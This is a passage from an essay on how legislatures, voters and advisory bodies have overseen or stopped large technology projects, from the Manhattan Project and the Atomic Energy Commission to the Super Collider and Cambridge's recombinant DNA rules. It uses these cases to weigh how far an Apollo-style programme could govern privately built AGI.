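Stimson had set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Atomic Archive lists its members as Bush, Conant, the scientist Karl Compton, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, William Clayton of the State Department and James Byrnes, a future secretary of state. Some of the project's scientists wanted a say in how the government used the bomb, and four of its leading physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, served as the committee's scientific advisers. On 1 June 1945 the committee also met executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, which had worked on the bomb. No sitting member of Congress belonged to the committee, so it heard more from industry than from the legislature about the future of atomic energy.

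On 31 May Lawrence suggested a demonstration that might persuade Japan to surrender. The others rejected the idea because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon might lose its shock value. OSTI reports that the group favoured dropping the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson passed this advice to Truman on 6 June. Bard later changed his mind and wrote that Japan should have a few days' warning.

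The best-known objection came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's head and one of the four scientific advisers, briefed the staff on 2 June, and a committee of scientists under the physicist James Franck then wrote a report on the bomb's political consequences. According to Atomic Archive, the Franck report called international control of atomic power the only way to stop an arms race. The scientists expected a surprise attack on Japan to make such a race inevitable, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place instead. They finished the report on 11 June, after Truman had already received the opposite recommendation. Franck took the report to Washington, and the four advisers considered a demonstration when they met at Los Alamos. On 16 June they replied that they could propose none likely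 to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to interest Roosevelt in the bomb in 1939, tried to reach Truman directly with a petition dated 17 July 1945. The petition, signed by 70 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. It went through army channels and reached Stimson's office only on 1 August. Truman had not seen it when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

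Prompt delivery might not have changed anything, since the Interim Committee had rejected a milder proposal from one of its own advisers. But the secrecy rules left the dissenters with nobody else to appeal to. A scientist who took the argument to a newspaper or an ordinary congressman would have broken the law, so the people who wanted to use the bomb also controlled whether the objections reached the president.

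### The fight over peacetime control

Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb's existence, and Congress had to decide who should control atomic energy in peacetime. The army helped draft the first serious proposal, the May-Johnson bill, named after Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that critics thought the bill gave the military too much power over the technology's future. It also set penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine for security breaches, according to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May sent the bill to his own committee, which heard Bush, Conant and Groves on 9 October 1945.

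Many scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at other project sites opposed the bill. They wanted to exchange research freely again after the war and feared that military control would prevent this. They organised, lobbied members of Congress and spoke to the press. They also had unusual prestige. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which describes how they became political activists, cites an article that called them "The Men Who Made the Bomb". According to the Department of Energy, several legislators joined them, the bill stalled in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

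With help from the scientists, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill on 20 December that would move control from the army to a civilian commission. His first version excluded the military altogether, according to the Nuclear Museum, and Groves objected that it was weak on security. As a compromise, the final version kept the civilian commission but added a military committee that could examine the commission's work on weapons and take its objections to higher authority. The House passed its version by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July 1946, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

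The scientists had won on civilian control but not on secrecy. The act restricted information about atomic energy so tightly that it caused a rift with Britain, which had taken part in the wartime project. It allowed the death penalty for disclosing atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States, a harsher punishment than any in the bill the scientists had defeated.

### A powerful agency and a powerful committee

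The president appointed the five civilian members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with the Senate's consent. The commission took over the Manhattan District's work, including making weapons. The reference site Surf Wiki describes its regulatory powers over nuclear science and technology as unprecedented. Congress told it to promote world peace, public welfare and free competition as well as national defence, although at first the government owned the country's nuclear fuel and the plants that made it.

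The same act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. It could send bills to both chambers, while most joint committees can only study and advise, so the same eighteen people shaped the law on atomic energy in the House and the Senate. It could summon witnesses and had its own staff. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", which meant volunteering information without being asked. Later laws gave the committee advance notice of certain decisions and a growing role in authorising the AEC's spending.

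NASA withheld the Phillips report despite a similar duty. The Joint Committee was better able to enforce its rights because it dealt with a single subject for decades and its members could see secret material. But the rest of Congress depended on what those eighteen members chose to pass on.

McMahon, who became the committee's chairman, pressed Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, and later members pushed for more reactors. The committee often complained that the AEC was too slow, and seldom that it was too eager. An informed legislature may therefore make a programme go faster and further, so more oversight would not necessarily mean more caution.

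### Why one agency could not promote and regulate nuclear power

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors and asked the AEC to both encourage the industry and license it. These two jobs conflicted. Strict safety rules could delay reactors or make them too expensive, which the agency's promoters would count as a failure. But weakening the rules could endanger people living near a plant, who had no way to check the agency's judgement for themselves.

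Public confidence fell as more companies applied to build reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had not properly considered environmental harm when licensing plants. The following year the agency held long hearings on its rules for emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its normal coolant. Experts from laboratories that worked for the AEC testified that they had doubts about the rules. Critics could now cite this testimony as evidence that the agency was putting the industry's growth before safety.

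Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over its research, development and weapons work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. In 1977 Congress moved the Energy Research and Development Administration into the new Department of Energy and abolished the Joint Committee. Splitting the AEC could not guarantee strict regulation, but it meant that no single agency had to both regulate the industry and answer for its growth. A "Manhattan Project" for AGI would face the same conflict if one agency both built the system and certified it as safe.

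### Did government oversight make the bomb the opposite of AI?

*Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a 2026 column in the newspaper *Mint*, argues that the Manhattan Project and AI development are "polar opposites". The government "initiated and oversaw the entire enterprise" that produced the bomb, whereas private companies started, funded and carried out AI development without comparable oversight. It also claims that the government understood exactly what kind of science it was dealing with.

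The executive branch controlled the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt and his advisers chose what to build and how much to spend, and the army controlled the result. The contractors did not own the bomb and could not sell it. Roosevelt could have ended the project in 1943, whereas no president has that kind of direct control over a private AI lab. The US government has intervened in particular cases, such as the reported export restrictions on Anthropic in 2026, but it has not set the labs' goals.

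The column's claim is largely false of Congress before August 1945. Congress had supplied about $2 billion, but nearly all of its members had no chance to oversee how it was spent. The claim about scientific understanding also holds for only a small part of the government. Nobody told Truman about the bomb while he was vice-president. The under secretary of war, who was asking Congress for the money, told three congressmen that he did not know what the project was.

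One of the column's own examples weakens its contrast between the Manhattan Project and AI companies on safety. Some scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, shared the concern at first but set it aside after consulting other scientists and reviewing their calculations. They were right, but the people building the bomb had assessed a possible danger to the whole world, and no legislature or independent body had checked their work. AI companies judge the risks of their own models in a similar way. The column argues more convincingly that wartime officials had a reason to hurry, since they hoped to avoid an invasion of Japan, while AI companies face no comparable emergency.

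Contrary to the column, an opinion article in Common Dreams argues that many of the differences between the two arms races are overstated. It concludes that scientists have "considerable influence and agency", and therefore a serious moral responsibility. The Manhattan Project only partly supports this. The Chicago scientists did not change how the bomb was used while their objections had to go through the army. Within a year of Hiroshima, scientists from the same project had helped defeat the army's bill, because by then they could speak publicly and Congress had to vote on the issue.

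## When did lawmakers or citizens change or stop a large technology project?

Congress ended two projects by cutting off their funding, a supersonic airliner in 1971 and a giant particle accelerator in 1993. In 1978, Austrian voters stopped a finished nuclear power station from opening. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a board of residents proposed safety conditions for genetic research, and the city council made them law. The Human Genome Project's ethics programme and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced research and advice, but neither had power over any project. Outsiders had the most success when developers needed something from them, usually money or permission.

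### Two projects that Congress stopped paying for

In the 1960s the US government began funding the development of a supersonic transport (SST), a passenger plane that would fly faster than sound. Boeing won the contract to build it. Congress supported the plane for about a decade, but opposition grew in 1970 because development had become much more expensive and environmental groups argued that the plane would be unbearably noisy and might damage the ozone layer. The House narrowly approved the year's funding in May, but the Senate removed it in December. The two chambers compromised by funding the SST until March 1971 and agreeing to hold a separate vote on it.

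The separate vote helped the plane's opponents, because members normally vote on a whole department's budget and few would reject all transport spending to stop one aircraft. On 18 March the House deleted $134 million for the prototypes. The vote was 217 to 204 according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I*, although other counts differ slightly. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* records.

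Boeing laid off more than 5,000 workers and closed the Seattle factory where it had spent four years on a prototype. In May, Time reported, the Nixon administration and the House Republican leadership revived the project for a few days. The Senate then voted 58 to 37 to remove $85.3 million for it, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*. William Proxmire, who had won a small cut in NASA's budget by one vote in 1963, sponsored the measure.

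Congress stopped Boeing's supersonic airliner by refusing to fund it, without banning it. This was enough because Boeing would not continue at its own expense. The vote would have achieved much less against a firm with willing private investors.

Twenty-two years later Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Physicists planned to send protons around a 54-mile circular tunnel and smash them together to learn about the origin of matter. The House voted against the collider three times before the project ended. In 1992 members voted 232 to 181 to end it, but a conference committee, which reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill, saved it, according to Time's *The $2 Billion Hole*. In June 1993 the House voted 280 to 150 for an amendment that cut $400 million from its funding and left the rest for shutting the project down,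 according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993).

The leaders of the appropriations committees kept the collider's critics out of that year's conference, and the bill came back with $640 million for construction. On 19 October the House voted 282 to 143 to return the bill to the conference with instructions to terminate the collider (AIP, *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*, 1993). The conferees agreed two days later in a two-hour meeting (AIP, *It's Over*, 1993). They kept the $640 million but allowed the Energy Department to spend it only on an orderly shutdown. AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993) reproduces the terms, which included up to 90 days' pay for contractors' employees who lost their jobs.

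The Senate approved the bill by 89 votes to 11, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*. Deseret News' *Clinton Reluctantly Kills Super Collider Project* (1993) reports that President Bill Clinton signed it but called the termination "a serious loss" to science.

By then the government had spent about $2 billion of a projected $11 billion, and the collider was about one-fifth complete, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider*. Some of the reasons for ending it concerned management. The original budget left out several crucial items, which came to light only after Congress had approved the project. Engineers had to design the superconducting magnets twice. In June 1993 Energy Department investigators found employees spending public money on parties, liquor and $56,000 worth of potted plants, and the energy secretary dismissed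 the consortium that ran the project.

Other reasons had little to do with the collider itself. In the key House vote, 81 of the 113 first-term members who took part opposed it. AIP observed that many of them had campaigned on cutting government spending and knew little about the programme. Members also resented the appropriations committees' power, and excluding the critics had increased that resentment.

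Physicists disagreed about the collider. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who worked on the physics of materials, thought particle physics was almost completely irrelevant to the rest of science, and many of his colleagues expected the collider to take money from their own fields. The American Physical Society's *October 1993* reports that cancelling the collider brought other areas of physics no extra funding. The cancellation most benefited Europe's Large Hadron Collider, in which American particle physicists lobbied for a larger role.

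Congress was entitled to cancel the collider and did so openly. But it acted late, partly because the early estimates were misleading, and many members based their votes more on the federal deficit than on the science. A legislature can decide how much a project is worth to the public without understanding it in detail, but it needs much more technical knowledge to decide whether the project is safe.

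### A finished power station that never opened

Austria completed its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, before its citizens voted on whether to use it. The main parties had supported nuclear power until the mid-1970s, when a protest movement began to change public opinion. In July 1978 parliament passed a law to allow the plant to open, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's government put that law to a referendum. According to Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung*, a majority in the lower chamber can send an ordinary law to the voters. The protesters pressed for a vote, but citizens had no power to force one.

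The Austrian government expected to win easily, according to *40 Jahre Zwentendorf*, by the conservation group Naturschutzbund. On 5 November 1978, voters rejected the law to open the Zwentendorf nuclear plant by 50.47 percent to 49.53 percent, a margin of 30,068 votes based on the count in Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*. Turnout was 64.1 percent, so slightly under a third of the electorate voted to keep the plant closed.

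Parliament accepted the referendum result and on 15 December unanimously passed a law banning nuclear power in Austria, which went further than the question on the ballot. The owners maintained the idle plant for years in case opinion changed, then agreed in March 1985 to liquidate the company. *After the Referendum*, a page on the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant's website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings (about €1.02 billion), including maintenance and liquidation.

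Some voters may have been judging Kreisky instead of the reactor. The House of Austrian History, a national museum, says he hinted during the campaign that he might resign if he lost. The opposition People's Party, which had turned against nuclear power "overnight", then campaigned much harder for a "no". Some members of Kreisky's own party also opposed the plant. He stayed in office after the defeat.

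PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, disputes that the 1978 result was only a verdict on Chancellor Kreisky. It cites a survey of 1,500 people in the summer of 1980, in which 52.5 percent would still have voted against opening the plant. Kreisky's future was no longer at stake, so the survey is useful evidence that the opposition to nuclear power was genuine. But its margin of error is about two and a half points either way, and the 1978 result would have been reversed if about 15,000 people had changed their minds. The survey therefore cannot show how that vote would have gone without Kreisky's hint.

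The referendum gave the decision not to open the Zwentendorf nuclear plant a legitimacy that a ministry or company could not have given it. But the vote came after the owners had paid to build the plant and before it could earn anything, which was the most expensive time to stop. A vote on the plans would have saved most of the money. Austrians had no such vote because the political parties agreed with one another when construction began.

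### Residents judge genetic research in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to convert a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. Some biologists feared that the altered bacteria might infect people outside the laboratory, and Nobel laureates took both sides. On 23 June the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, published its safety rules, the *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*, which sorted laboratories into four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the least hazardous work to P4 for the most hazardous. But the guidelines governed only research that the NIH supported.

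The Cambridge city council held its first public hearing on the same day. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned of a "Frankenstein" crawling out of the laboratory, and residents outside carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a review board.

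City manager James Sullivan chose the members himself. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two other designs. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have split into camps that tried to win over the neutral members. He expected a board of biologists to repeat the dispute within their profession, because he doubted he could find experts without a fixed opinion. He also objected to letting scientists with an interest in the experiments control them.

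He therefore invited residents "from different walks of life". His letter names nine people, though later accounts give a smaller number:

- the city's health commissioner, as chair
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a structural engineer
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
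- an academic who worked on urban and environmental policy
- a doctor certified in infectious diseases

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, not whether the research was worth doing. The board could request laboratory plans and reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and, with his approval, hire consultants. The board could only advise the health commissioner, so the elected council kept the final decision.

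Members met twice a week for four months and ran the inquiry like a jury trial, with arguments from both sides, according to Cambridge Day (2026). The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In December they unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

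Their additions were quite technical. Laboratories had to write a manual for every procedure and train all staff to avoid accidents. P3 experiments had to use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Scientists had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics and, as far as the available methods allowed, check whether any of the bacteria were living in workers' intestines. The board also wanted each institution's safety committee to include laboratory technicians and at least one community member with no connection to the institution.

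The council adopted these rules on 7 February 1977 by 9 votes to 0, with Vellucci in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) created a permanent city committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their facilities. The ordinance prohibited experiments more hazardous than those the board had approved. It covered "all recombinant DNA experiments" in the city, so laboratories had to follow the rules even if they took no NIH money.

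The board is good evidence that people without specialist training can judge a technical risk if they have enough time and can question experts. The Harvard Crimson found that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute over the research, both admired the board's work.

However, some members had medical expertise, and the board began with federal guidelines that specialists had written. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists in favour of the research had the more polished argument, and a lay panel may find it hard to tell a polished argument from a sound one. In the fifty years since, the research has caused no known public health crisis. This supports the board's conclusion, but the residents never had to identify a danger that most experts had missed, so a panel that approved whatever most experts proposed would have reached the same conclusion.

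### When companies came to Cambridge

In 1980, the biotechnology company Biogen announced plans to move to Cambridge. City officials could do little to block it, according to The Harvard Crimson (1980), because the ordinance let anyone who followed the guidelines do the research. Vellucci promised to seek a ban on P3 work by private firms.

The council regulated the firms instead. In 1981 it voted 8 to 1, with Vellucci opposed, to allow large-scale commercial research and manufacturing under annual inspections and employee health checks. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that firms also had to help pay for professional enforcement staff. Councillor Saundra Graham saw no reason for the public to subsidise private profits, and said private industry could not be left to regulate itself. The current version of the rules, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA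 Ordinance* (2022), expressly applies to corporations, firms and partnerships.

Biogen still opened its laboratory in Cambridge in 1983. Today 130 biotechnology companies hold city permits, according to Cambridge Day. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the country's most restrictive biosafety ordinance unexpectedly created a good environment for business and anchored the industry there. One plausible reason is that companies knew the rules and had less cause to fear another public revolt. But the firms also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so it is hard to know how many would have come without the ordinance. The safer conclusion is that strict local rules did not drive the industry away.

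Cambridge had more power over its laboratories than most towns would have over a modern software company. An inspector can visit a laboratory building, and the Cambridge scientists wanted to stay near two particular universities. A company that can easily move its work to another city has less reason to accept a city's conditions.

### Money for ethics in the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. The two American agencies that funded it, the NIH and the Department of Energy, set aside 3 to 5 percent of their genome budgets for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. This money paid for work on genetic privacy, consent, and the danger that insurers or employers would discriminate against people because of their genes.

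The programme's researchers could publish a warning but had no authority to delay or alter the sequencing. Critics pointed out that the agencies running the project chose and paid the people who studied its consequences. A House committee concluded in 1992 that the programme had no adequate way of turning its findings into policy, and called for an independent body to do so. Congress did not ban genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment until 2008, five years after the project ended.

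The programme's defenders can reply that most of the harms it studied came from the use of genetic information, not from the sequencing, so legislators were the right people to act on its work. A guaranteed share of the budget also gave scholars time to study problems before they became urgent. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral recommends the Genome Project as a better model for AI than nuclear weapons. If AI developers copied only the project's ethics budget, they would produce more knowledge about who might benefit or suffer, but the same people would still make all five decisions.

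### Congress's own experts

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it was tired of depending on the executive branch for technical advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett had complained that committees often relied on the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces the first bill to Representative Emilio Daddario, who had failed to get a definite answer from NASA about the rising cost of its launch complex.

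The office's governing board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, could summon witnesses and demand documents. Executive agencies had to give the office information on request. Committee chairs could request studies, and the staff hired outside specialists to help. Congress limited the staff to 143 employees for much of the office's life. Over 23 years, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. The reports set out a technology's likely effects and Congress's options, but did not recommend specific policies.

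Some of the office's reports took 18 months or more, and members complained that these reports arrived after Congress had decided. Critics also said that the office duplicated the work of other agencies and heard too little from ordinary citizens, although former staff rejected the latter criticism.

The most damaging complaint about the office was that it was biased. In the 1980s it doubted that the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles, would work. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but accused some of its staff of wanting to discredit the shield. Representative Rush Holt later defended the office's report, saying it had simply found that the technology would not work as its supporters claimed. Democrats had controlled the House throughout the office's existence, so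 Republicans had some reason to suspect that it served the majority.

Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised a smaller government. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort to cut the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), admitted that it had done a good job but argued that other agencies could do the same work. House and Senate negotiators agreed to end its funding on 27 July 1995. Its director, Roger Herdman, objected that Congress had created the office to avoid advice shaped by the agendas of the executive branch and industry, according to Sternberg, in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*.

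The office had received $21.3 million in its last full year, about 1 percent of what the government had lost on the Super Collider. The Harvard Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) calls the saving from closing it "largely symbolic". Congress never repealed the law that created the office and could reopen it by funding it. The House included $6 million for this in 2019, but the final act left it out.

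Congress has since asked its auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to do some of the work. The GAO completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a dedicated science office with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. Congress has therefore had some technical advice since 1995. But a legislature can stop funding its own experts, as it can any other public programme, and is most tempted to do so when their advice is unwelcome.

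### The cases against the five decisions

| Case | What to build | How much to spend | How to do it safely | Who benefits | When to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Congress withdrew its support | Congress refused further money | Noise and ozone fears influenced the vote | Not decided | Congress, at the prototype stage |
| Super Collider, 1993 | Congress withdrew its support | Congress paid only for closure | Not at issue | Staff received termination pay | Congress, at one-fifth complete |
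| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Parliament banned nuclear power after the vote | Owners had already spent the money | Voters could only accept or reject the plant | Not decided | Voters, before the plant opened |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Council banned the most hazardous experiments | Not decided; firms later helped pay for inspection | Board proposed the rules and council enacted them | Not decided | Council paused the work; the city could close laboratories |
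| Genome ethics programme, from 1990 | No power | Received 3 to 5 percent of the US genome budgets | Research only | Research only | No power |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–95 | Advice to Congress | Advice to Congress | Advice to Congress | Advice to Congress | Advice to Congress |

Outsiders did not decide who would share in a project's gains in any of the six cases. Legislators and voters found it easier to stop a project or make it safer than to distribute its gains, perhaps because two of the projects ended before producing any and a third never produced electricity.

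These cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because historians can find them through a vote, a board's report or a budget line. Failed attempts are much less famous. The Senate came close to cutting Apollo's budget in June 1964, for example, and a successful cut would probably appear in lists like this one. Many large projects never faced a serious challenge. The sample is therefore a poor guide to how often outsiders change a project, and anyone who relied on it alone would probably overestimate how often they succeed.

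A count of votes and closures would also miss influence that leaves no record. Officials may drop a plan because they expect a legislature to reject it, and engineers may make a design safer because they expect an inspection.

The sample also contains few private projects. Boeing depended on federal money for its airliner, and the American government paid for the collider. Only the Cambridge ordinance clearly bound companies that were spending investors' money, and it set safety rules for their work without giving the city a say in what they made.

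## How far does the Apollo model apply to privately built AGI?

The Apollo model applies only in part to private AGI, because Congress influenced the Moon programme mainly by paying for it. AI companies raise their own money, so a legislature that wants similar influence over AGI has to use other powers, such as licences, building permits and export rules, none of which covers all five decisions. Apollo was also a single American programme with a clear finish, while several companies are pursuing AGI with no clear finish.

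### The case for an AGI moonshot

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, replied that Apollo would be a better model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat who works on the geopolitics of AGI at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. Both share the commission's goal of US leadership in AGI but disagree with it about how to get there.

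Their first argument is that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, and they offer nuclear power as a warning. By their count it has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet the public turned against it because people associated it with the bomb and feared invisible radiation. They expect a secret, military AGI programme to arouse the same suspicion, and to concentrate power in a few hands. But the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest also reduced public trust in nuclear power, and an open, civilian AGI agency could have the same conflict.

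Chessen and Martell also argue that AGI will be useful in many fields rather than a single "wonder weapon", so the country that applies it most widely should gain the most. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby similarly suggests that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on who puts AI to work across the economy. Chessen and Martell doubt that America would win a contest to build power stations and data centres, since China plans 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

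Their programme has seven aims:

1. Spread AI through American society, with public education and local advisers for small businesses, like the extension offices that advise farmers.
2. Develop civilian uses in education, health care, government and cyber defence.
3. Fund approaches to AGI that companies neglect, in case one of them works better than the transformer, the design behind today's language models.
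4. Pay for research on safety and security, including the protection of expensive models from theft.
5. Build a national store of data, including records of how experts solve difficult problems.
6. Expand electricity production, particularly from nuclear fission.
7. Use diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating.

The programme Chessen and Martell propose is open and civilian, and several of its aims would spread the benefits widely. They say much less about who would decide. They hope for a population able to "participate meaningfully in AI governance", but they propose no procedure for it. Nor do they explain how Congress would choose among the seven aims, or what would happen if voters wanted the programme to end. They praise Apollo for its transparency, but NASA kept the Phillips report from Congress for fourteen months. They also hope a moonshot would unite the nation,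 but most Americans in the 1960s thought Apollo cost too much.

Leader's *Charting a New Course* (2023) has a similar gap. Writing after OpenAI's boardroom crisis, Leader argued that democratic governments should build AGI themselves, combining the central command of the Manhattan Project, the public engagement of Apollo and the decentralised research of ARPANET, the government-funded computer network that preceded the internet. He proposes an act of Congress and a national agency, so elected politicians would at least set the terms. But he mostly takes inspiring goals, communication and education from Apollo. He hopes citizens would come to support the programme as they learned about it, but learning about it would not give them the power to change it.

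Chessen and Martell's list also looks rather unlike Apollo. NASA had one overriding task, and everything else it did either served that task or was a by-product. Spreading a technology among millions of businesses is closer to the work of the farm advisers they mention. They seem to value Apollo mainly as an example of a large public project that was neither secret nor military. That is a reasonable use of the comparison, but it doesn't show how to govern companies that are already building AGI.

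### Who sets the aim and who can refuse to pay

Private companies did most of the work on Apollo and received most of its budget. North American Aviation built the spacecraft, and Boeing, Grumman and many smaller firms built other parts. It would therefore be misleading to describe Apollo as public and AGI as private merely because of who employs the engineers.

The important difference is that NASA set the aim and could withhold payment. North American could not decide to build a spacecraft for Mars instead, and it had no other customer for a lunar one. When General Phillips lost confidence in the company, NASA could consider giving some of the work to somebody else. Officials who lose confidence in OpenAI or Anthropic can stop buying from that company, but it has other customers and can keep building.

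Apollo depended on an annual budget, so NASA would have run out of money if Congress had done nothing. A private AI project continues until somebody stops it. Congressional deadlock, which would have threatened Apollo, therefore helps an AI company that wants to be left alone.

Investors now have the power to withhold money and have begun to show some reluctance. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion in combined market value on one Thursday in October, after they reported their results. Weak growth in Google's search business and the cost of AI both contributed to the fall. Google, Meta and Amazon had spent more cash in the quarter than their operations brought in. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

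Investors could slow AI development quite sharply by refusing to fund it, but they would base that decision on whether they expected a return. A model that makes money while putting other people at risk is a good investment unless the risk eventually costs the company money. Customers can also withhold money, but paying for a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing to everything its maker does next.

Private finance also makes stopping more expensive for everybody else. The economic historian Adam Tooze considers money the main difference between AI and the bomb. His *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026) cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock-market crash. AI investment, by contrast, is now large enough to affect national growth. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, attributes the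 economy's momentum to AI investment and consumer spending. The official figures in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later revised that quarter's growth up to 4.3 percent, partly because investment had been higher than first estimated.

These figures combine AI with other investment, so they cannot be used to estimate how much damage a halt would do. Even so, a government that ordered one would have to expect slower growth and losses for many people with pensions and savings. That would probably make a halt harder than cancelling Apollo, which was already difficult because the programme's supporters in Congress had jobs in their districts to protect.

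### How the sums compare

Chessen and Martell say that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) a year. That share is closer to each project's peak annual spending than to its average. They give the modern equivalent as $100 billion, but 0.4 percent of current US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion, would be nearer $130 billion.

The four largest builders of data centres plan to spend several times as much in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles their forecasts for capital expenditure, or spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers.

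| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. The midpoint, $730 billion, is about 2.3 percent of a $32 trillion economy, or nearly six times Apollo's share. Any GDP figure between $31 trillion and $33 trillion gives a result between 2.2 and 2.4 percent.

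However, much of this money has little to do with building AGI. Amazon's total includes its shops and warehouses, and by Fitzgerald's figures only about two-thirds of its capital spending in the third quarter went to its cloud business. Cloud companies also rent out storage and computing for ordinary business software. Many of the new chips will run existing AI products for customers rather than train more capable ones. The companies also build data centres abroad, so comparing their worldwide spending with American GDP inflates the share. By Fitzgerald's count, neither Amazon nor Google used the word "superintelligence" when discussing its results.

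The total also excludes SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Researchers' salaries are excluded too. Adding the computing bills of OpenAI and Anthropic would risk counting some of the same data centres twice, since both rent capacity from the large cloud companies.

Nobody outside the four companies knows exactly how much of their spending goes towards AGI. If it were about 18 percent, AGI would take up as large a share of GDP as Apollo did. If it were half, the share would be nearly three times Apollo's.

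The comparison also weakens the case for using an Apollo-sized public programme to control AGI development. Congress paid for all of Apollo, but if it spent $130 billion a year on AGI, it would be adding to a much larger private effort, and the companies could carry on without accepting its conditions.

### A goal, a finish and one builder

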